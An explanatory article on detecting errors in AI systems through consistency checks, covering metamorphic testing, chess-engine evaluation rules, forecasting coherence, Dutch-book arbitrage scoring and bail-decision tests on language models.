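# Finding flaws in AI-generated work by checking outputs against one another

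## What a consistency check can prove without knowing the right answer

A consistency check tests whether two or more outputs of an AI system can all be right at once. It doesn't require knowing the ground truth, which is the correct answer to a question, even if nobody can know it yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, introduce the idea with a football forecast. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, the tournament's opening round, because no team can win the cup without doing so. If the model answers 40% instead, at least one of its two forecasts is wrong, and anyone could have shown this in 2023, three years before the tournament.

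Argentina has since reached the final and lost 1–0 to Spain after extra time, according to FIFA's *Spain complete unprecedented global double* (2026). That result is little help in grading the forecasts. It does not show that 50% was wrong, because a team with an even chance of winning loses half the time. But 50% and 40% could not both be right, and that could be known before the tournament was played.

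Checks of this kind matter most where nobody can grade the outputs one by one. Sometimes the system is better than its judges. People can see that a chess engine won a game, but nobody can say with authority whether its nineteenth move was the best one. Sometimes the outcome lies in the future. In law, experts disagree about the right decision, and the decision itself can make it impossible to check. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody will learn whether that suspect would have committed a crime on release. Cost is another obstacle. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that confidence in a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) can require tests on millions of inputs. People cannot label that many by hand, and they may not agree on what a correct answer looks like.

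### The rule and the proof

Fluri and colleagues build each check on a consistency rule: if the inputs stand in a certain relation, their correct answers must stand in a certain relation too. Call the relation between the inputs P and the relation between the answers Q. When P holds for the inputs x₁, x₂, and so on, Q holds for their ground truths y₁, y₂, and so on. The tester does not know the ground truths and puts the model's outputs in their place. With f(x) for the output of the model f on the input x, the requirement becomes:

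P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the football example, x₁ is the question of whether Argentina will win the cup, and x₂ is whether it will survive the group stage. P is the condition that the event in x₁ cannot happen without the event in x₂. Q is the condition that y₁ ≤ y₂. A person must be able to verify both conditions but doesn't need to estimate Argentina's chances.

A set of outputs that breaks the rule is a violation, and we can prove that it contains an error without knowing any correct answer. Suppose that P holds and the outputs fail Q. Because P holds, the ground truths satisfy Q. If every output matched its ground truth, the outputs would satisfy Q too. They don't, so at least one output differs from its ground truth.

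A consistency check can show that at least one of two answers is wrong without showing which one. Suppose a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, which it must do to win. If the right figures were 50% and 90%, only the group-stage forecast was wrong. If they were 10% and 40%, only the cup forecast was wrong, and if they were 15% and 95%, both were. The check also gives a minimum size for the errors, though no maximum. The cup forecast is ten percentage points higher than the group-stage forecast when it should be no higher, so the two errors add up to at least ten points, and at least one forecast is off by five or more.

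A single violation proves that a model is inconsistent. For most rules, it is hard to prove that a model obeys the rule on every possible input, and even that proof would not show that its answers are right. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes three consistency checks, although its forecasts carry no information about what will happen. Its answer never changes when a question is reworded. The probabilities it gives for an event happening and not happening always add up to 100%. It also obeys the World Cup rule, since 50% is not less than 50%.

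Real models fail this way too, though less extremely. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, three of them built on professional exams, and altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant sentences. They measured how consistently OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the variants, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored 0.8 or higher. In 77.7% of those cases, the model had given the same wrong answer to every variant.

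Passing a consistency check doesn't prove that an answer is right, but it can be evidence that the answer is right. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the rest. Most of the errors were still among the highly consistent answers, because those made up nearly 90% of the total. Measuring how strong that evidence is requires a sample with known answers, and these figures come only from finance.

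### Testing programs without an oracle

Software testers faced the same difficulty long before language models. They call any means of telling whether a program's output is right an "oracle", and for many programs they have none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program again on a deliberately changed input and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be.

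For example, sin(x) = sin(180° − x) for every angle x, so a programmer can test a sine program without knowing the correct value of sin(29°) by running it on 29° and 151° and comparing the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. The program may still have a bug if they agree, since one that returned twice the sine would pass at every angle.

Chen and colleagues work through several harder cases, including a program that finds the shortest route between two points, a and c, in a network whose links run both ways. On a large network it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c, and the distances from a to any stop on the route and from that stop to c must add up to the same total. Queries for the reverse route and for the two parts of the route expose a mistake in a single line of their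 faulty program.

Another of their examples is odder, and I think more instructive than the route-finder.

In one example, a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations gives the correct solution to a system of three equations, which anyone can confirm by substituting it back. When the same equations are listed in a different order, the program reports that no solution exists. Checking the original answer would have missed this bug because that answer was right.

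Fluri and colleagues describe their own method as an instance of metamorphic testing. What they add is the setting: the correct answers lie beyond human knowledge and are not merely expensive to get. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, stay with ordinary language tasks, where they could compare the method with labelled answers. In one test they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", meaning that there was no clear relation, and after a paraphrase of the input it answered that the sentence did follow. The clash reveals a fault before anyone works out which answer is right. (It was "neutral": the text did not establish that the man it described was performing.)

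Consistency checks save effort because one rule works for any number of inputs. Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules from earlier research and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on three models, which newer models have since surpassed. On average, the outputs broke the rule in 18% of tests, but rates for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%.

### False alarms and missed errors

Some of those alarms were not real errors. A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and its completeness is the degree to which it finds the errors that exist. Either property is easy to get alone, since a check that never raises an alarm is sound and one that flags every output misses nothing. *GenMorph* (2023), which presents a technique for discovering metamorphic rules automatically, uses the usual testing terms for the two kinds of failure. A false positive is a correct run that the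 test flags, which reduces soundness. A false negative is a faulty run that the test passes, which reduces completeness.

Researchers define these words differently. Correnson and Steinhöfel, who study tools for finding bugs, use "soundness" in the sense given here, as do Fluri and colleagues. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, reverses the terms, calling an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. He also argues that the labels swap whenever one changes what counts as the desirable case, so it helps to look up an author's definition before comparing claims.

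Researchers disagree about whether missed errors or false alarms are worse. Meyer holds that a missed error generally does more damage, but concedes that programmers abandon a tool when too many false alarms hide its useful warnings. Fluri and colleagues mostly choose soundness and accept that they will find fewer bugs. They expect this choice to become harder to maintain as models improve and errors grow rarer. People or trustworthy models would then have to check more doubtful alarms.

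How much a violation proves depends largely on the rule. A hard rule, like the one about the World Cup, is always true, so a violation proves that something is wrong. A soft rule is only usually true. One example, from the catalogue compiled by Cho and colleagues, is that changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should make the sentiment of a text stronger. It often does, but a model can break this rule in a particular case without contradicting itself.

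A rule that has no exceptions in theory can become unreliable in practice. Two questions with the same meaning always have the same answer, but a program that rewrites questions automatically will sometimes change the meaning and cause a false alarm. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still acknowledge that a few bad ones may remain. Comparing outputs can also be unreliable. Two free-text answers can differ in wording and both be acceptable, so Cho and colleagues had to use a similarity score with a cut-off to decide which answers counted as the same.

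They also inspected 937 violations by hand, and about 62% were real errors, according to Terragni. Nearly four in ten were therefore false alarms, which is tolerable if a person can dismiss each one in seconds but not if each takes an afternoon. Testing against labelled answers also caught more faults than the rules did. Even when a violation is real, its cause can be hard to find. A failing test in ordinary software leads to a particular place in the code, but Terragni notes that the cause in a language model may lie somewhere among billions of parameters, the numbers the model acquired in training.

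### What there is to compare

The examples so far mostly compare answers to related questions, but the same reasoning applies to repeated answers to one question. If the question has only one right answer, two different answers cannot both be right. This is also true when the answers come from different models, because the right answer depends only on the question. A sum has only one right answer, but a request for a good title does not. One can also compare different work products, such as a report and the spreadsheet behind it. If the report gives a total of 40 and the spreadsheet gives 37, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of who or what wrote them.

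A language model's answers to the same question differ because its words are chosen partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample, and a second sample from the same question may diverge from the first at any token.

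Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, those become about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at T = 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, and software treats a setting of 0 as always choosing that token.

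Temperature 0 should in principle make a model repeat itself exactly, but Fluri and colleagues found that OpenAI's models still varied somewhat at that setting. A clash between two related answers might therefore be only noise. To reduce that noise, they ran each forecasting question several times and took the median. They also asked the models the same question four times, instead of asking four paraphrases of it, and counted how often the forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points. Chance accounted for less than 20% of the large violations they had found with paraphrases.

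## Testing logical rules on chess engines, forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested their method on three tasks where individual answers were hard to check. Chess was the only one where computers were already far better than people. Most of the chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. Leela searches possible continuations and evaluates positions with a neural network. Each evaluated position counts as one node, and the main tests allowed 400 nodes.

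Leela gives every position an evaluation between −1 and 1, which is the expected result for the player to move if both sides play as well as possible. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. An evaluation of 0.4 could mean a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of a draw, or a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing. No person can say whether 0.4 is right for a complicated position, but the rules of chess make some pairs of positions equally good, and an amateur can recognise those pairs.

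### Four rules for a chess engine

The first rule is that an engine's evaluation should be the same before and after a forced move, since the player has no alternative. A move is forced when it is the only legal one, for example when the king is in check and can only escape to a single square.

Board transformations rotate or reflect the whole board. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling is a joint move of the king and rook from their starting squares, so both depend on which way the board faces. Nothing else in chess does, so rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling doesn't change either side's chances. Position mirroring swaps White's and Black's setups and works for any position.

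The last rule is that if the move Leela recommends is the best one, playing it should leave the expected result about the same. The expected result normally changes slightly as the game gets shorter and less uncertain, so the researchers did not count small changes as failures.

The researchers tested three of the rules on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Masters rarely reach positions without pawns, so for board transformations the researchers generated 200,000 random pawnless positions, giving both sides the same four pieces. They compared seven rotated or reflected versions of each and recorded the largest gap between evaluations, which gave this rule more chances to fail than the others. The table shows how often the gap exceeded a given size.

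| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, and means at least one of the two evaluations is off by 0.25 or more. Leela produced gaps that large in about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions. Such failures can decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%, because White could then force checkmate.

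### Shallow search

Leela became more consistent when it searched more. In the recommended-move test, the researchers raised the search limit from 400 nodes to 3,200. Gaps over 0.05 fell from 19.5% of positions to 6.5%, and gaps over 0.25 became about 6.6 times less common. Both fell by a smaller factor than the eightfold increase in search. Each doubling of the search removed roughly a third to a half of these gaps.

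A chess player who read the paper objected that Leela had not been shown to be superhuman at these settings. Leela competes with the best engines in tournaments, where it searches far more than 1,600 nodes. The player estimated that at one node it plays about as well as a human expert. On the player's computer, Leela found the same winning rook move in both positions of one mirrored pair after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds.

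The researchers replied by citing a published estimate that a 2021 version of Leela would be rated about 3000 at 100 nodes and 3300 at 1,000 on the scale used for human players. No person has reached 3000. People who work on Leela also told the researchers that newer versions are probably superhuman at as few as 20 nodes. After a private exchange, the player withdrew most of the objection and accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman at a few hundred nodes, though probably not at one node.

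That settles how strong the engine was, but it doesn't refute the player's other observation that a few more seconds of search fixed this particular mistake.

Results for Stockfish, another leading engine, also suggest that the amount of search strongly affects consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested it with a neural network for evaluating positions and with an older, handwritten formula. They gave each version enough search to match Leela's playing strength, about 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. Both versions broke all four rules. The formula evaluates positions less accurately, but with its larger search, that version was more consistent on most of the rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers cut its search to 81,000 nodes. For board transformations, the share of positions with gaps over 0.5 rose from 0.4% to 6.9%.

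Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reached a more negative conclusion, that testing logical rules is not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. They repeated an earlier study in which Stockfish had broken every rule tested, and they got the same result under the original conditions, which included a search only ten half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn). Stockfish was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. They also report a depth beyond which the checks stop working.

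The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fault. A programmer looking for a bug learns little from an inconsistency that goes away with more search, since a shallow search is bound to miss things. But the cause of a wrong evaluation doesn't matter to someone relying on it. If an engine evaluates a position very differently when the board is turned around, at least one of the evaluations is wrong at that depth, and the user may not be able to run a deeper search.

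Language models do much worse at this than chess engines. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by a half-turn. In the best result, only 10.6% of the pairs received two evaluations within 300 centipawns (a three-pawn advantage) of each other. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. An average of the gaps between evaluations would have hidden these errors, because it can include only pairs with two ordinary scores. Depending on the model, between 32 and 366 of the 500 pairs had them.

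### Forecasts that contradict each other

The forecasting tests used the spring 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has replaced both several times since, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models. Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 questions, with 1,220 variants in all, and scored the answers against four rules. Scores run from 0 to 1, and they called a violation "strong" if it scored above 0.2.

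For negation, they asked for the probability that something would happen and the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 1, and the score is how far their sum is from 1. For paraphrase, they asked the same question in four wordings, and the score is the highest probability minus the lowest.

Monotonicity applies to quantities that can only move in one direction. The men's 100-metre record cannot get slower, so a forecast for 2040 should be no slower than one for 2025. The researchers asked for forecasts for five different years and computed ρ, a rank correlation that is 1 when the forecasts are in the right order and −1 when they are in reverse order. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 for the right order and 1 for the reverse.

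Bayes' rule connects four probabilities. Take A to be a Republican victory in the 2024 US presidential election and B to be a Republican win in the popular vote. A model gives the probability of A, of B, of A if B happens, and of B if A happens. There are then two ways to calculate the probability that both happen, and they must agree:

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

The score is the square root of the difference between the two sides. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation at temperature 0.

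| Rule | Number of tests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In many of its worst negation failures, GPT-3.5 either misread the word "not" or reasoned about the right event and then gave the probability of the opposite one. These mistakes had little to do with forecasting. GPT-4 handled negation correctly in these tests, although its probabilities for an event and its negation still did not always sum to 1.

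The figures for Bayes' rule look worse than those for negation partly because the Bayes score is a square root. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50%, B 60%, B given A 80%, and A given B 60%. The probability of both events is then 40% by one calculation (50% × 80%) and 36% by the other (60% × 60%). The difference is 0.04, whose square root gives a score of 0.2, and any higher score counts as a strong violation. A negation pair is a strong violation only if its two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

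Comparing the two models on Bayes' rule avoids that problem because the same scoring applies to both. Fluri and colleagues saw little improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on this rule and suggested that more complicated checks may keep finding errors as models improve. But the evidence is thin, with only 51 tests. Their table lists 35 strong violations for GPT-3.5 and 30 for GPT-4, and at a temperature of 0.5 GPT-4 did worse, with 38 against 33 for GPT-3.5.

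To test whether chance could explain the violations, the researchers repeated questions word for word. GPT-3.5 produced strong violations in 6% of these tests, compared with about 30% when the questions were paraphrased. This result is weaker evidence about GPT-4, which had far fewer failures on paraphrased questions.

Some of the remaining failures may come from bad paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers missed when checking by hand. One published example asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050, and one of its paraphrases asks about 100 "casualties", which usually include the wounded. A forecaster would be right to give the paraphrase a higher probability, but the test would count the difference as an inconsistency.

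GPT-4 also helped write the questions for monotonicity and Bayes' rule. Its contradictions on these questions are still errors, and Fluri and colleagues argue that the measured failure rates are, if anything, too low, because a model may find it easier to answer the kind of question it writes.

### Bail and human rights

People may disagree about a legal decision but still agree that certain pairs of decisions are absurd. For example, a worse criminal record should never turn a refusal of bail into a release. The researchers tested this rule by asking GPT-3.5 whether defendants should be released on bail. They used the records of 1,560 people from data that ProPublica, a news organisation, had gathered to investigate a tool for predicting reoffending. For each person, they made five versions with a worse criminal record and five with a better one by changing the seriousness of the charge,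 the number of earlier convictions or the number of juvenile charges. They kept age and sex the same.

At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 broke the rule for 78 of the 1,560 defendants, or 5%. In most of these cases, the answer only moved to or from "undecided", for instance from a refusal to "undecided" after the record got worse. The answer reversed between yes and no in just ten cases, and in three of those GPT-3.5 refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. At temperature 0.5 there were 21 violations, including two yes-no reversals. Fluri and colleagues consider even one such case unacceptable in a real court.

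The researchers asked about bail rather than whether the defendant would reoffend because one more crime on a record need not raise the true chance of reoffending. The chance could even fall after some number of crimes, though this is unlikely. But releasing somebody because their record is worse would be unfair whatever the statistics showed. This rule therefore rests on a widely shared judgment about fairness, while the chess rules follow from the game itself.

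The researchers think there were few violations because each case was described by only a handful of facts. With inputs like these, a model can be consistent by following a simple rule, such as refusing bail to anyone with more than a certain number of convictions, even if its decisions are unfair or legally wrong.

Their other legal test used a small language model trained to predict whether a case involved a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right about 82% of the time. Each case is a list of facts, and for 500 cases the researchers had GPT-3.5 reword one fact and checked that its meaning had not changed. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction seldom flipped, and only if the model's original probability was close to 50%.

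Then they reworded the fact that counted most in the model's decision. They could identify it because they had access to the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each fact contributes. The new wording changed 50% of the model's predictions of no breach to predictions of a breach. Only 7% flipped the other way. A tester who had reworded facts at random would have concluded that the model was very stable.

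### Looking for violations on purpose

To target their chess tests without looking inside the model, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly selects and alters the most promising candidates. It began with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by how much rotating the board 180 degrees changed Leela's evaluation. It kept the positions with the biggest changes, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and made small random alterations such as moving one piece. After at most 20 rounds it started again with new positions, until it had tried 50,000.

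With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the algorithm found up to nine times as many large failures as testing 50,000 random positions did, but fewer small ones. The researchers ran the algorithm again to check whether the result was stable, and found a gap of more than 1, larger than any in the random sample.

An online summary by the researchers gives a higher figure of up to 40 times. It seems to describe an earlier version of the paper, since its other chess results match that version. Fluri and colleagues posted the first version in June 2023 and the final version, which gives the figure of nine, that October.

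A targeted search can show that a serious failure exists, but not how often a user would encounter one. If the algorithm finds large gaps in 1% of the positions it tries, that rate depends on how well it searches for them. Random positions from real games give a better estimate for ordinary use, though they may miss the worst cases. In the recommended-move test, 400,000 positions contained no gap over 0.75 once Leela searched 1,600 nodes.

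Finding failures in a strong system can also take a lot of computing. In the first version of the paper, the chess experiments took 73.5 days of graphics processor time, while the forecasting and bail tests cost less than $600 in OpenAI fees. Fluri and colleagues expect violations to become so rare in better models that only a targeted search will find them. In theory, a search with unlimited time could find any contradiction that is quick to verify, but nobody knows whether the important ones can be found in a reasonable time.

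## Scoring forecasts by guaranteed betting losses

Fluri and colleagues scored each rule on its own scale, so their results could not show whether a model was worse at negation or at Bayes' rule. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put all the rules on one scale by calculating how much money a forecaster would be certain to lose if it had to bet at its own probabilities.

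Suppose a model gives the Democratic and the Republican candidate in a US presidential election a 60% chance each. Someone offers it two tickets, one that pays $1 if the Democrat wins and one that pays $1 if the Republican wins. Each ticket is worth 60 cents to the model, so it should be willing to pay $1.20 for the pair. Only one candidate can win, so the seller pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. This is called a Dutch book, a set of bets at a forecaster's stated probabilities that loses the forecaster money whatever happens.

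If the probabilities add up to less than 100%, the bettor buys tickets from the model instead of selling them to it. If the model had given each candidate 40%, and nobody else could win, a bettor could have bought both tickets for 80 cents and been sure of collecting $1. Probabilities that obey the laws of probability are called coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

### Turning a sure loss into a score

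The 20-cent loss is a poor measure of how incoherent the model is, because nothing limits the number of tickets. A bettor could sell the model a million pairs at $1.20 each, and could do the same with a model whose two probabilities added up to 101%, so every incoherent forecaster would lose an unlimited amount.

Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine that the forecaster changes its prices as people trade, using a scheme Robin Hanson described in 2002. Suppose a bettor moves the price of a ticket from q to p. If the event happens, the bettor gains log p − log q dollars, using natural logarithms. If it doesn't happen, the bettor gains log(1 − p) − log(1 − q), which is a loss when p is higher than q. Once the bettor has made the prices coherent, no further guaranteed gains are possible.

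The arbitrage profit is the largest gain a bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the tickets in a set. The guaranteed gain for each choice of prices is the smallest total gain across every way the events could turn out together.

For negation, this leads to a short formula. Let a be the probability a model gives to an event and b the probability it gives to the event not happening. The bettor moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. If the event happens, the bettor gains log(p/a) + log(p/(1 − b)). If it doesn't, the gain is log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − p)/b). Raising p increases the first of these sums and reduces the second, so the guaranteed gain is largest where they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the arbitrage profit V:

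V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

When a and b add up to 1, the two square roots also add up to 1, and the profit is zero. If a model answers 50% and 60%, the sum is √0.2 + √0.3, or about 0.995, and V is about 0.01. The bettor moves the prices to roughly 45% and 55% and gains about one cent whether or not the event happens.

Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at 0.01, so a set of answers fails if it would lose a cent or more. A loss of one cent is equivalent to giving the two parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. Giving two candidates a 60% chance each would score about 0.04 if one of them had to win.

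### Why the size of a contradiction matters

A pass-or-fail test would reject almost every forecaster. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next has technically contradicted itself, but that is no reason to ignore its forecasts. Arbitrage profit penalizes such small contradictions only lightly. Answers of 50% and 51% to a negation pair exceed 100% by one point, a tenth of the excess for 50% and 60%, but their score is about 0.0001, a hundredth as large.

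The score also depends on how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%. A negation pair of 50% and 60% adds up to ten points too many, and a pair of 89% and 1% adds up to ten points too few. Fluri and colleagues' scoring treats these as equally bad. But the two answers in the second pair imply an 11% and a 1% chance that the event won't happen, an elevenfold difference that would matter a great deal to an insurer. The formula gives that pair a loss of about 0.057, more than five times the first pair's loss.

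The losses for all the rules are in the same unit, so they can be averaged into one score for a forecaster. Some rules are harder to satisfy than others, though, because a rule that involves four forecasts leaves more room for error than one that involves two.

Paleka and colleagues used a second score as well. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Its answers would contradict each other slightly by chance, and the score measures how far a real model's contradictions exceed that level. They set the threshold so that roughly the same answers would fail under both scores.

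### Ten rules

In the table, A, B and C are events, and "P(B if A)" is the probability of B given that A happens.

| Rule | What coherent probabilities satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A cannot happen without B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
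| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than P(A) + P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

The Consequence rule is the World Cup rule. The conditional rule is closely related to Bayes' rule, but to apply it, the tester asks directly for the chance that A and B both happen.

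Expected evidence is less familiar. Two of the test questions are whether the space industry's yearly revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026. Suppose a model forecasts a 50% chance that the Democrats win, with a 30% chance that revenue passes $1 trillion if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. To be consistent, its overall forecast for revenue passing $1 trillion must be 20%.

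### From single questions to scored sets

Paleka and colleagues automated most of the work so they could apply the rules on a large scale. They started with base questions whose outcomes were known. After filtering, they had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that closed between May and August 2024. Another 1,000 came from news articles published that July and August.

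Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so questions written from articles tend to have the answer "yes". To balance the answers, a model changed some of the details in the questions. For instance, a question about whether Tesla would upgrade the software in 1.5 million cars in China became one about Ford in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up the outcomes, and was wrong less than 5% of the time when the researchers tested it.

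Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o combined the base questions into sets that a rule applied to. A model rated possible pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the highest-rated ones, because random combinations would have produced absurd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%.

In a further check, a model rejected sets with faulty logic. One example of faulty logic in its instructions is inferring that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents in 2050 from the premise that at least half of the world's people will live there. The inference would hold with today's population, but nobody knows how many people there will be in 2050. Any faulty set that this check misses can cause a false alarm.

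Finally, the researchers asked the forecaster each question in a separate query, so that it could not adjust one answer to fit another, and calculated the losses. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each rule, but o1-preview, an expensive early reasoning model from OpenAI, answered only 50.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Because the researchers knew the outcomes, they could calculate each forecaster's Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between its stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A lower score is better. They then measured how closely the Brier scores correlated with the arbitrage profit a bettor could make against each forecaster. A positive correlation means that forecasters who would lose more money to a bettor also tend to be less accurate.

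The table gives these correlations for both sets of questions. It also shows how often o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced, reached the failure threshold.

| Rule | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures, site | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
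| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | n/a | n/a |

The two conditional rules predicted accuracy well on both sets, but negation did so only on the site questions. Combining all ten rules gave a moderate correlation with accuracy. The correlation was higher using the chance-based score, reaching 0.85 on the site questions and 0.66 on the news questions.

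These figures come from very few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, most of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 15 forecasters. They excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always guessing 50%, because forecasters that were both inaccurate and incoherent would have inflated the correlation.

With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Neither the −0.36 for negation nor the combined 0.49 on news questions meets that threshold, so the negation result is no evidence that incoherent forecasters are more accurate. Many of the forecasters were also the same model with a different prompt, so they were not independent.

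The conditional rule passes this test on both sets. However, it was the best of ten rules on the site questions, and choosing the best result after the fact overstates how good the rule is. Its 0.71 on the news questions is reassuring, but the same forecasters answered both sets, so the two results are not fully independent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which scored forecasts of stock returns, found an even closer match between arbitrage profit and Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across models.

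General ability may also explain the correlation, since better models may be both more coherent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The correlation was 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Coherence scores from all ten rules together correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49, while scores from the conditional rule correlated much more strongly. Comparing models of similar general ability would be a stronger test of whether coherence helps predict accuracy.

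The Brier score is an imperfect measure here because a strong model whose training data ends early can score worse than a weaker model with more recent information.

### A test with no answers until 2028

Coherence would be most useful for questions about the distant future, for which nobody can calculate a Brier score yet. So Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that close at the start of 2028 and turned them into 3,000 sets, 300 for each rule. One question asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and another asks whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row.

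The researchers tried the test on one forecaster, GPT-4o with written reasoning. It failed 49% of the negation sets and 66% of the conditional sets, but only 7% of the consequence sets. The test is harder to contaminate than an ordinary benchmark because, even if the questions appear in a model's training data, there are no answers to memorise. A developer could still train a model to give coherent answers to these questions, so the researchers suggest keeping part of any future version secret.

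It is still unknown whether a good result on this test means good forecasts for 2028. The correlations above come from questions that closed within a few months in 2024, and Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that they also hold over longer periods.

### Always answering 50%

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the negation, paraphrase and consequence rules. Paleka and colleagues point out that it also satisfies the expected evidence rule, and working through the table shows that it satisfies the "and-or", "and" and "or" rules too. Its Brier score is 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

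The forecaster breaks the other three rules. The conditional rule requires the probability of A and B together to be 50% × 50%, or 25%, but the forecaster gives 50%. That would lose about 0.07, seven times the failure threshold. The double conditional rule requires 12.5%, and the "but" rule would require 50% to equal 50% + 50%.

On the news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy. This may be because a rule that an uninformed forecaster can satisfy without effort is unlikely to help identify who is well informed. The pattern is weaker on the site questions, where the "but" rule's correlation was only 0.20.

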